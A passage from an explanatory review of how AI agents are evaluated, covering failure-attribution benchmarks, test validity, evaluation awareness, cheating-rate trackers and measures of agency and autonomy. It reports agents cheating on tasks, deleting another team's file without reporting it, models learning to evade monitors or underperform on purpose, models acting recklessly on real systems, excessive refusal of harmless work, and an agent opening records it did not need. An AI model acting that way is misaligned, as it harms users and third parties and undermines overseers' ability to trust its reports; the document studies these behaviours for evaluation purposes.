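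The judges were working from incomplete records, since Who&When includes what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed traces from three systems and includes the prompts, tool results and configuration behind every step. Given this full record, their best method that only reads the trace averaged 65.9% accuracy in identifying the agent and 30.3% in identifying the step. Without the inputs and configuration, those figures fell to 54% and 17%, so the full record helped proportionally more with the step than with the agent. The judge also knew the task's correct answer in these tests. When it didn't, as is usual for a shop investigating a live complaint, step accuracy was 26.1%.

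Some of the shortfall comes from the labels. Before Chen and colleagues' annotators discussed their answers, their agreement on the step was 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That probably means two annotators picked the same step about two times in three. No judge could be expected to score 100% on such labels, but 30% is far below the rate at which the annotators agreed with each other.

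Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report step accuracy of 52.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 50.8% for Claude Opus 5 on Who&When's shorter traces. On the longer traces, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 39.3%, and Opus 5 scored 35.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long traces, so the gap between the two Claude models would be a single trace.

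Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the internal activations of small open models. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the best prompt got 14.3% step accuracy on the shorter traces, while a probe got 47.6%. They conclude that the models contain information about the failing step that does not appear in their answers. They may be right, but the comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled Who&When traces and could have learned patterns in where the labels fall.

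Such regularities can be very strong. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a rule that always names the last step, without reading the trace, is right 96% of the time on one set of retail traces. Many of those runs failed because the agent left something undone, and the annotators marked the error at the step where it gave up. A GPT-4o judge tended to name an earlier cause and did worse than the rule. Most of its mistakes came from using a different definition of "decisive" from the annotators'. When the researchers told the judge to look for the step where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose to 85% on one set of traces and 31% on another, still below the rule on both. Step accuracy means little without the score of a rule like this for comparison.

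Exact matching may also be stricter than a developer needs. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat each human label as marking a region of the trace rather than an exact step. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, their tool flagged a step within one place of 66% of the labelled failures in one set of traces, and within three places of 83%. The judge may name several steps, which raises the odds of a hit, but its flags would still help a developer with a long trace to read.

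### Planted errors are easier to find

Labelling failures by hand is slow, and annotators disagree. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids both problems by planting the errors. Its pipeline replays the first part of a successful run exactly, injects one mistake and lets the run continue to failure. The researchers know which step went wrong because they chose it. The pipeline produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, in three modalities.

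Judges appear far more capable on this benchmark. Su and colleagues (October 2026) left its single-agent traces out of their tests because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". They give no score for those traces, but their results on the multi-agent traces also suggest that judges are more capable here. The table shows step accuracy in percent for models that read the trace directly.

| Model | Who&When, longer traces | Who&When, shorter traces | TraceElephant | Who&When Pro, multi-agent |
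|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 26.0 | 52.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 27.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.1 | 18.3 | 23.3 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.3 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12.1 | 11.1 | 32.4 | 72.4 |

Every model did at least twice as well on planted errors as on natural ones. Part of this gap would exist even if the errors were alike, because planted errors have exact labels and natural ones have disputed labels, but the gap seems too large for that to be the whole explanation. In a planted failure, the steps before the mistake come from a successful run, and the mistake itself comes from outside that run. An agent that fails on its own has often taken several dubious steps before the decisive one, so planted mistakes should be easier to spot.

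In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also planted errors, and they set five conditions that a planted error had to meet to count as evidence. One was that nobody could detect it merely from the way it was made. Their first set failed this condition because each edit left a mark in the trace that a trivial rule found every time. They could not determine whether the second set passed, and human reviewers had validated neither set. Who&When Pro uses a different procedure, so this doesn't show that its errors have the same flaw. But for now, "nearly saturated" describes planted errors in single-agent runs, and expecting similar accuracy when a real refund goes wrong would be a mistake.

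### Testing a suspect by running it again

A judge that only reads a trace can't test what would have happened if a step had been different. *DoVer* (2025) therefore treats the judge's answer as an "untested hypothesis". The developer edits the suspected message, plan or tool call, then runs the system again to see whether it gets further. When Chen and colleagues let their judge check its answers by rerunning parts of a trace, average step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a modest gain for the extra work.

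One rerun proves little, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. It is more informative to resume the run many times with the step corrected and many times with it unchanged, and compare:

$$\Delta_t = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ unchanged})$$

If the agent recovers from the uncorrected step in most reruns, $\Delta_t$ will be small, and the original failure was due more to bad luck later in the run. In the two-error run, $\Delta_5$ would depend on how often the agent repeats its mistake with the email.

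A rerun also has to start from the exact state the original run was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then resumed each from five identical copies. Restarted with the same random seed, the copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed after the restart. Once they saved that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

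Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test used a fixed script instead of a model, and the final scores never differed, so nobody knows how often this problem would mislead a developer. It would be easy to miss, because comparing the copies with each other doesn't reveal it. They want anyone who blames a failure on an earlier step to report how closely an unedited rerun matches the original. They found no existing method that reports this.

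### Checking every span

Instead of hunting for one decisive step, an evaluator can check them all. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, work with spans, the units in which tracing software records activity. A span might be a single model call or tool call, and an agent's span contains the spans of everything it did, so the trace forms a tree. Their method has four stages:

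1. A judge examines each span at the bottom of the tree separately. It scores a model call from 1 to 5 on following instructions and on sound reasoning, and a tool call on whether it did what the agent needed. It also looks for error messages and evasive answers. A span fails if any score is below a set threshold.
2. Failures pass up the tree. By default, a parent span fails if at least one of its children fails.
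3. The developer follows the failures back down from the top to the spans where they began, and reads the judge's reasons.
4. A separate set of checks looks at each agent's work as a whole: whether it kept to its plan, used the right tools, wasted calls and answered the full question.

Madvil and colleagues show why it is useful to check both single spans and the whole run. Their example is an agent that had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video and ended up inventing them. The checks on single spans caught the invented figures and a malformed tool call. The checks on the whole run also caught the invented figures, along with irrelevant searches and repeated calls, but missed the malformed call.

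In the two-error refund run, this method could flag both the £83 and the misdirected email, because it doesn't require identifying which of them made the run fail. The developer gets a list of faults to fix but doesn't learn which mattered most.

The method was tested on TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 traces in which annotators marked 841 errors, between five and six per trace. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, 82% of the spans the method flagged on research tasks were ones the annotators had marked, as were 86% on coding tasks. When GPT-5.4 read each whole trace in one go, the figures were 29% and 7%, and some coding traces were too long for it to read. Splitting the work up made the flags more accurate, but these percentages don't show how many of the marked errors the method found. An evaluator could score well while missing many of them.

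The labels are unreliable here too. In one TRAIL trace, the model made the same malformed call four times, but the annotators put the first two errors on the tool's span and the other two on the model's. The rule that one failure marks the parent as failed is also crude, as Madvil and colleagues accept, because a harmless formatting slip in a long run fails the entire run.

### Before, during or after the run

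All of these methods work on a finished trace, after the £83 has gone. Zhao and colleagues built CatchBench to measure how much an auditor can catch before a run from the agent's configuration alone, during the run from the steps so far, and after the run from the complete trace.

The check before the run looked for tools that the agent's task did not need, which are a risk rather than a failure. Across 1,187 configurations, flagging every tool scored 0.601 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unneeded tools found. A set of simple rules scored 0.654 and a language model 0.695, so neither was much better than flagging everything. One source of configurations always listed the needed tool first, so a rule that flagged every tool after the first got a perfect score on it.

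One study tested whether a method could predict failure from the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a run's steps. It measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a failing run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, and set 0.70 as the threshold for a useful warning. On coding tasks, one method reached 0.742 after a quarter of the run, but a model that used only length reached 0.794, because failed runs tended to be shorter. Predicting from length would not help in practice, because the length of the first quarter reveals the length of the whole run, which nobody knows while the agent is still working.

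On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, no method reached 0.70 at any point, even with the complete trace. The methods mostly used structural features, such as the number of events and the dependencies between steps. A refund of £83, for example, has the same structure as a refund of £38. Language models that read the content might give better warnings, but Zhao and colleagues did not test them on unfinished runs.

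GPT-5.5 read the content of Who&When's 126 shorter traces after the runs had ended and correctly named the decisive step in 45.2% of them. Zhao and colleagues separately tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which were right in 45% to 50%.

Comparing these numbers doesn't show whether failures are easier to catch at one point than another, because each number comes from a different question with different labels. Only the test on unfinished runs changes the amount of evidence and keeps everything else the same. For customer service, the setting closest to the refund agent, CatchBench has not yet found a method that gives a dependable early warning.

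### Harmful steps in successful runs

Failure attribution starts from a failed task. In the prying run, the agent opened fourteen customers' records and then refunded the right customer the right amount, so $Z(\tau) = 1$ and there is no failure to attribute. Who&When, Who&When Pro and TraceElephant contain only failed runs, so they would exclude it.

*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case. A team of agents had to find out who owned a radio station and whether he was a character actor, and it gave the correct name. But one agent spent eight rounds searching on the wrong question, and another reasoned that the man was a software engineer but answered "yes" when asked whether he was an actor. A single label for the whole run would be "correct" despite both errors. The paper's tool lets annotators write their own questions and answer them for each step, whatever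 the outcome of the run. TRAIL's annotators also marked errors in successful runs, though most of their categories concern competence, such as poor planning or misuse of tools, rather than harm to other people.

The counterfactual definition can still help if $Z$ measures something other than success, but somebody has to write the rule for $Z$ first. For example, let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 only if the agent opened no record that it didn't need. The prying run then counts as a failure, and the decisive step is step 3, where the model asked for a search by surname. Looking up the customer by reference at that point would have kept the other thirteen records closed.

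## Whether tests of agents measure what they claim

A test is valid to the degree that it measures what its makers say it measures. Reliability, when the word describes a test rather than an agent, means only that repeating the test gives the same result, so a reliable test can still be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a grader that marks answers to a question about the capital of France by searching for the word "Paris". It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, so repeating the test won't expose the mistake.

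Tests of agents have the same problem. Caban cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, presumably because the correct result in those tasks was an unchanged database. That agent would pass the same tasks on every run, so its outcome consistency would be a perfect 1.

A test with a sound scoring rule may still cover only the part of a property that is easiest to score, or its scores may not predict what happens outside the test.

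### Simulated users and AI judges

Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer, and some use another to grade the run. Caban argues that the errors of each stage compound:

$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

$V_1$ is how closely the tasks match the ability the test is meant to measure, $V_2$ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and $V_3$ is how well the grader agrees with an independent human standard. Each runs from 0 to 1. If a test loses 30% of its validity in the tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the grading, its overall validity under the formula is at most $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.42$.

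Caban presents this as a heuristic rather than a theorem, and it assumes the errors are independent. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks are flawed and the judge misgrades 25, all among the flawed ones. Then 70 results are still good, although multiplying the two rates would give only 52 or 53. Caban worries more about the opposite case, in which one company's models write the tasks, play the user and grade the run, and their shared biases make every stage look better than it is.

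Errors can also make a score too high or too low, and a product of fractions can't show which. The do-nothing agent's score was too high. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, broken checks made agents look 28% worse at Chrome browser tasks than they were.

The formula has not yet produced a complete figure for a real benchmark. For τ-bench, Caban estimates $V_1$ at 0.62, and $V_2$ at 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. But the $V_1$ estimate comes from the airline tasks, while both $V_2$ estimates come from the retail tasks. τ-bench has no $V_3$ because its check on the final database involves no second grader who could disagree. Caban therefore gives no total for τ-bench or for the other three benchmarks in the analysis.

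The evidence about individual stages is firmer. In a study that Caban cites, Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, which is more than many of the differences that developers advertise between one model and the next. Simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. They made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

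AI judges are much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Researchers usually measure their agreement with humans using Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In one comparison that Caban reports, two humans scored 0.84 against each other. A word-matching rule scored 0.05 against human graders, a single small model 0.57 and a panel of three language models 0.43, so adding judges evidently didn't help. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) report agreement of 0.78 to 0.82 on safety tests, about as high as between humans. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that an AI judge was highly effective at spotting cheating by coding agents when the cases were unambiguous.

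A judge that works well on one benchmark may be close to useless on another, so its developers have to check it on each one. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 report no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. That count overstates the problem because it includes τ-bench and other benchmarks that grade with a fixed rule, where Caban accepts that such a measure is meaningless. Caban also had three language models repeat the classification of the papers and quote the evidence for each answer, and 8% to 10% of their quotations did not appear in the papers.

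### Coverage

Even a well-graded test cannot measure a behaviour it leaves out. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) compared popular benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. A language model sorted 194,955 benchmark questions into the code's categories. It placed five under autonomy and none under evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research.

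Later citations have overstated this result. Caban says it covers the entire public benchmark corpus, but the questions came from six sets: MMLU, BBQ, Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. All six ask a model questions and check the answers, and none lets it act through tools. Prandi and colleagues listed SWE-bench, which does test agents, among the benchmarks that developers commonly report, but did not include it in the six. An exam question can hardly test whether an agent hides its actions, so a count of zero was almost certain from the start.

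The model's sorting was also imperfect. On a sample labelled by experts, it found about three-quarters of the capabilities they had marked, so it may have missed a few relevant questions. It also placed 88,648 of MMLU's questions under "tendency to hallucinate", because it counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Much of the apparent coverage of that category therefore consists of questions that only test knowledge.

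Newer tests fill part of the gap. Emmerson and colleagues built the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that draws 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks and covers 18 models. One of its four categories is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Each item appears in four rewritten versions and one invented workplace scenario with documents, a conversation history and some pressure to finish the task. Anthropic's models average 75.4 out of 100 on loss of control and Mistral's average 25.2, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour.

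The index also offers a worst-case view, which keeps only a model's lowest score on each item and lowers scores by 14 to 37 points. Emmerson and colleagues infer that averages hide weak behaviour, which is plausible, but the lowest of several scores would tend to fall below the average by chance even if the rewording made no difference. A model that independently passes each of five versions 90% of the time would pass all five only $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of the time, a fall of 31 points. A human checker also thought that about one in six of the sampled rewrites no longer tested the same harm as the original. To separate the effect of wording from chance, the testers would need to run the unchanged item five times and compare the lowest scores.

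The label "loss of control" covers behaviours as different as deception and self-replication. A model's written response to a workplace scenario is some evidence about deception or power-seeking, but weak evidence about whether an agent could copy itself to another machine. Some researchers now test for self-replication directly, in simulated escape scenarios. Readers may also infer more from a score than it can support. Only 10 of 21 people who tried the dashboard said they understood what its scores do not represent.

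### Choice of categories

Even when a test covers a behaviour, its designers must choose which aspects to score. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*, audited fifteen agent benchmarks on six axes. They gave a benchmark 0 if it did not cover an axis, 1 if its tasks only exercised the axis, and 2 if it scored or labelled the axis directly.

| Axis | What it concerns | Benchmarks scoring 2 |
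|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Choosing and operating tools | 9 |
| Security | Resisting malicious content | 4 |
| Trajectory | Which step went wrong, and how | 3 |
| Control decisions | When to act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover | 2 |
| Memory and state | Stale or contaminated information | 1 |
| Efficiency | Unneeded steps, cost and delay | 0 |

The audit depends on its two authors' judgement, and the choice of benchmarks affects the totals. The main text and the detailed table each list fifteen benchmarks, but three of the names differ. The three that appear only in the table all score 2 on security. One of the three that appear only in the text, OSWorld-Human, is designed to measure how many steps an agent wastes, so including it might have changed the zero for efficiency. None of the axes isolates the fault in the prying run, where the refund agent opened thirteen records it did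 not need, although the paper lists privacy leaks among the possible consequences of an error.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri then tested eight models on 1,342 invented items and found that the top-scoring model changed with the axis, so a buyer's choice would depend on which axis they looked at. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest on control decisions and on diagnosing faulty trajectories, with about 0.95 on both. But it scored only 0.28 on continuing harmless work when the material contained planted instructions, because it refused too much. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.98 on that measure, 0.91 on control and 0.82 on trajectories.

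The format of the questions also mattered. The models matched the expected diagnosis 69% to 95% of the time when they chose from a list of possible faults. When they had to describe the fault in their own words, agreement fell by 14 to 40 points for every model, so the first version partly measured the ability to choose from a list.

These results do not establish a lasting ranking of the models, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri stress. The models judged written descriptions instead of doing the work, each took the test once per format, and no human checked the answer key. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the items and the answers, which may have favoured another Claude model.

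### The gap between test and use

Test results matter to a deployer because they might predict how an agent will behave in real use, but that prediction can fail if the agent recognises the test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, mixed transcripts of tests with transcripts of real use and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Tests were easier to recognise when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task.

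Those models are now old, and developers now treat test recognition as a routine problem. The assessment of chemical and biological misuse in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that models can learn in training to evade monitors because this is the most efficient way to earn reward.

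A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. If it does, the test results will usually make the model look better than it is. For example, a refund agent might look up one record when it thinks the shop is testing it, but fourteen in normal use.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models acted on real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged this behaviour misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment. Believing they were in a simulation seems to have made the models less careful, whereas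 the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. The incidents also undermine a common defence of alarming test results, that the model behaved that way only because it knew it was in a test. Such a model is still dangerous if it can mistake a real system for a simulated one.

Sometimes the agent behaves much the same, but the people around it change. In Project Vend, a Claude-based agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with customers by chat. After early losses, newer models and better tools made the business largely profitable. A version of the agent also ran a vending machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters talked it into dropping its prices to zero and giving away most of its stock. This was not a controlled comparison, because the reporters were trying to break the agent and the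 set-ups differed. Still, anyone who had only the figures from Anthropic's offices would have badly misjudged the newsroom trial, and other customers will also ask for free things.

### Gray Swan's test of cheating

Measuring a single, named behaviour instead of "safety" in general can improve validity. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models and keeps the scenarios private so they stay out of training data. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from the tracker that appear in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

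| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five runs of each scenario variant. How much these results can show depends partly on the total number of runs. If each scenario had one variant, a model would make 125 runs, and a single run would account for 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably have several variants.

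As in Zhou and colleagues' tests, more runs wouldn't help much with the main uncertainty, which here is whether another 25 scenarios would have given a similar average. If a model's average rate is $p$ over $S$ scenarios, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error in that average, is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{S}}$$

It reaches this maximum when the model always cheats in some scenarios and never in the others. The maximum would be about 10 percentage points each for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the 12-point gap between them could be due to chance. For Claude Opus 5.5 it would be 4 points, about the same as the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon. The 47-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance. Since every model faces the same scenarios, comparing the models scenario by scenario might distinguish some of the closer pairs.

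At the low end, the number of scenarios limits what the test can show about other situations. By the $3/n$ rule of thumb, a model that never cheated in the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to 12% of similar situations. This assumes that Gray Swan's scenarios are a random sample of real work, which is unlikely because researchers wrote them to give agents a chance to cheat.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In an example that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store, so it deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This looks more like carelessness with other people's property than an attempt to get a higher score. A single percentage combines the two, even though a business might tolerate one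 and not the other.

Other testers define cheating differently. The UK's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. An AI monitor reads each trajectory, and because it may miss cases, the institute calls its cheating rates lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but it also warns that its search tool may have missed some.

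*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into its tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can check whether an agent took one. This automatic detection works only for the shortcuts the designer planted, not for others that agents find themselves.

The best check on Gray Swan's results is a second test by different people, such as CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in October 2026. It tests for shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Opus 5.5 does well and Grok badly on both tests, which suggests that the tests measure something in common. But Opus 5.5's rate on CheatBench is nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test, so neither figure can be treated as its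 general rate of cheating.

Judging by complaints, cheating is also a small part of what goes wrong in practice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents, sorted by an AI classifier. About 43% concern overeagerness, 17% destructive actions, and 6% reward hacking, the technical name for this kind of cheating. Users notice a deleted folder more readily than a faked test result, so the true share of cheating could be much higher. Still, a low cheating rate would not reassure a deployer who mainly worries about an agent doing too much, nor does it mean the agent will resist manipulation. In the tracker's test of hidden malicious instructions, attacks on two Google models succeeded only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, yet no Google model was among the seven that cheated least.

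### The case for imperfect tests

Few critics want to abandon these tests. Despite the complaints about missing checks, Caban says scores are still informative. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, both called the tests artificial and said they poorly reflected behaviour in commercial products, but defended them as a way to reduce blind spots.

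This defence is stronger when a test catches an agent cheating than when it finds nothing. If the agent cheats, the developer knows it will do so in at least one setting, however artificial, and can investigate before release. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because the agent may have recognised the test, the judge may have missed something, or the test may not have included a scenario in which the agent would cheat.

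Gray Swan argues that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher, as TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports. This is a reasonable guess, since a habit learned in training could easily appear elsewhere. Testing the prediction would require observing the same models in real work and comparing their ranking there with their ranking on the low-stakes tasks.

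For a shop choosing a model for its refund agent, the current evidence is good enough to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash if cheating is the concern, but not to predict how many of the shop's 10,000 daily runs will involve cheating. A rate of 0.8% would mean 80 a day, but that figure comes from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, which may not resemble the complaints the shop receives. The shop would learn more by writing a few dozen test complaints of its own, including some that tempt the agent to open records it doesn't need.

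## Agency and autonomy as measurable quantities

A low cheating rate is little evidence about an agent's other behaviour. Some researchers would rather measure two broader properties, agency (how hard an agent pursues its goals) and autonomy (how far it acts without people). A regulator could then limit these properties without listing every bad act in advance, but someone would first have to distinguish them from capability and from each other.

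An AI system can have a lot of capability and little agency, or the reverse. A system that can prove theorems and diagnose rare diseases has hardly any agency if it only answers questions, does nothing between them, and drops a line of work as soon as the user changes the subject. A crude booking agent trying to get a table at a full restaurant could have a lot of agency even if it can do little more than fill in a form. It might resubmit the form every minute, try other dates, open a second account when the restaurant blocks the first, and never check whether the customer still wants to go.

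Autonomy is different from persistence. If the owner makes the booking agent wait for approval before each submission, the agent has little autonomy because a person decides on every action. But it is as persistent as before and may send approval requests all night.

Definitions of autonomy and agency vary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and agency as the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. By these definitions, an agent that can use only a calculator but is designed to run unsupervised all day has low agency and high autonomy.

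### Three ways to score the refund agent

Feng and colleagues rank autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At level 1, a shop clerk would handle the kettle complaint and ask the agent to find the order. At level 2, the two would divide the work, and the clerk could take over at any point. At level 3, the agent would run the case but ask the clerk's advice, for instance about whether a cracked lid deserves a full refund. At level 4, the agent would do everything except approve the £38 refund, which the clerk would do. At level 5, the clerk could only read the log or switch the agent off. The kettle run was level 5, but the shop could build all five versions with the same model and tools, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision.

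Their definition of a user fits this case awkwardly because the user is whoever makes the initial request, here the customer, while the oversight that matters is the shop's. The levels make more sense for the refund agent if a clerk takes the user's role.

Feng and colleagues want third parties to issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a new tool could invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it with no human help. If it reached a set success rate, it would count as level 5. Otherwise, they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it reached that rate.

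This procedure makes the level depend on capability again. The booking agent would get a low level because it would fail most tasks on its own, even though it never asks anyone for anything. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which can differ a lot from how much involvement its design requires.

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, read the scaffold's code, without running the agent, and give it a lower, middle or higher score on five attributes. Three raters tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source agent framework. The table applies their criteria to the refund agent, assuming the shop runs it in an isolated container, caps the number of turns and keeps logs. The last column gives the raters' agreement on the AutoGen applications, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

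| Attribute | What the rater looks for | Refund agent | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | No tools, fixed tools or freedom to run any code | Middle | 0.30 |
| Environment | How well the set-up isolates the agent | Middle | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Whether interactions are fixed, capped or unlimited | Middle | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Whether the agent always, sometimes or never consults a person | Higher | 0.65 |
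| Observability | Dashboards for users, logs only or neither | Middle | 0.47 |

Code inspection takes little effort, and it can catch a risky configuration before anyone runs the agent. Seven of the ten applications never consulted the user, and eight could run arbitrary code. Actions matter most for harm, but the raters agreed least about them, partly because developers add their own tools, which the framework's settings don't reveal. The scale is also coarse. A refund tool capped at £50 and one with no cap both count as "fixed tools". The clean run and the prying run, in which the agent opened fourteen customers' records, get identical scores because they used the same code.

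*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes an agent by a profile instead of a single level. The profile covers autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality, each rated from 0 to 5. The table gives the paper's four worked examples and adds the refund agent, rated by the same criteria, assuming it passes unusual cases to a clerk.

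| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Refund agent | 4 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 |

The refund agent's efficacy is hard to place on the scale, which distinguishes simulated environments, environments the agent affects only through people, and physical environments. The refund agent moves money without a human in between but doesn't handle physical objects, so it fits none of these categories well. Still, its profile shows that it needs little human involvement but can't do very much, which the other two methods don't show. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a profile describes a particular deployment and can change when the same model gets new tools.

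These scales are not interchangeable, even where their labels match. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This is true on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where level 5 means performing all tasks without oversight. But a shop can already reach level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale by removing the clerk.

### Boddy and Joseph's proposal

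All three methods describe the system around the model or what it can do. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to measure a disposition inside the model and adjust it. They argue that benchmarks such as τ-bench conflate intelligence with agency. An agent can complete more tasks by being cleverer or by trying harder, and a success rate doesn't separate the two. They hope to reduce the safety risks of agents while keeping some of the benefits. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed addressing the same risks with "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it.

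They divide agency into three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and habits of decision across tasks. A rigid refund agent might insist on searching by surname even after the shop gives it a better tool.
- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking. An independent refund agent would assume that "the kettle" means the most recent order.
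- **Goal persistence** is how far it keeps pursuing a goal past obstacles by changing its approach. If the payment system rejected the £38, a persistent agent might try a bank transfer or store credit.

Independent operation overlaps with what Feng and colleagues call autonomy, but here it refers to an agent's inclination to act without asking anyone, rather than its permission to do so. An agent with this inclination may still have to wait for a person's approval.

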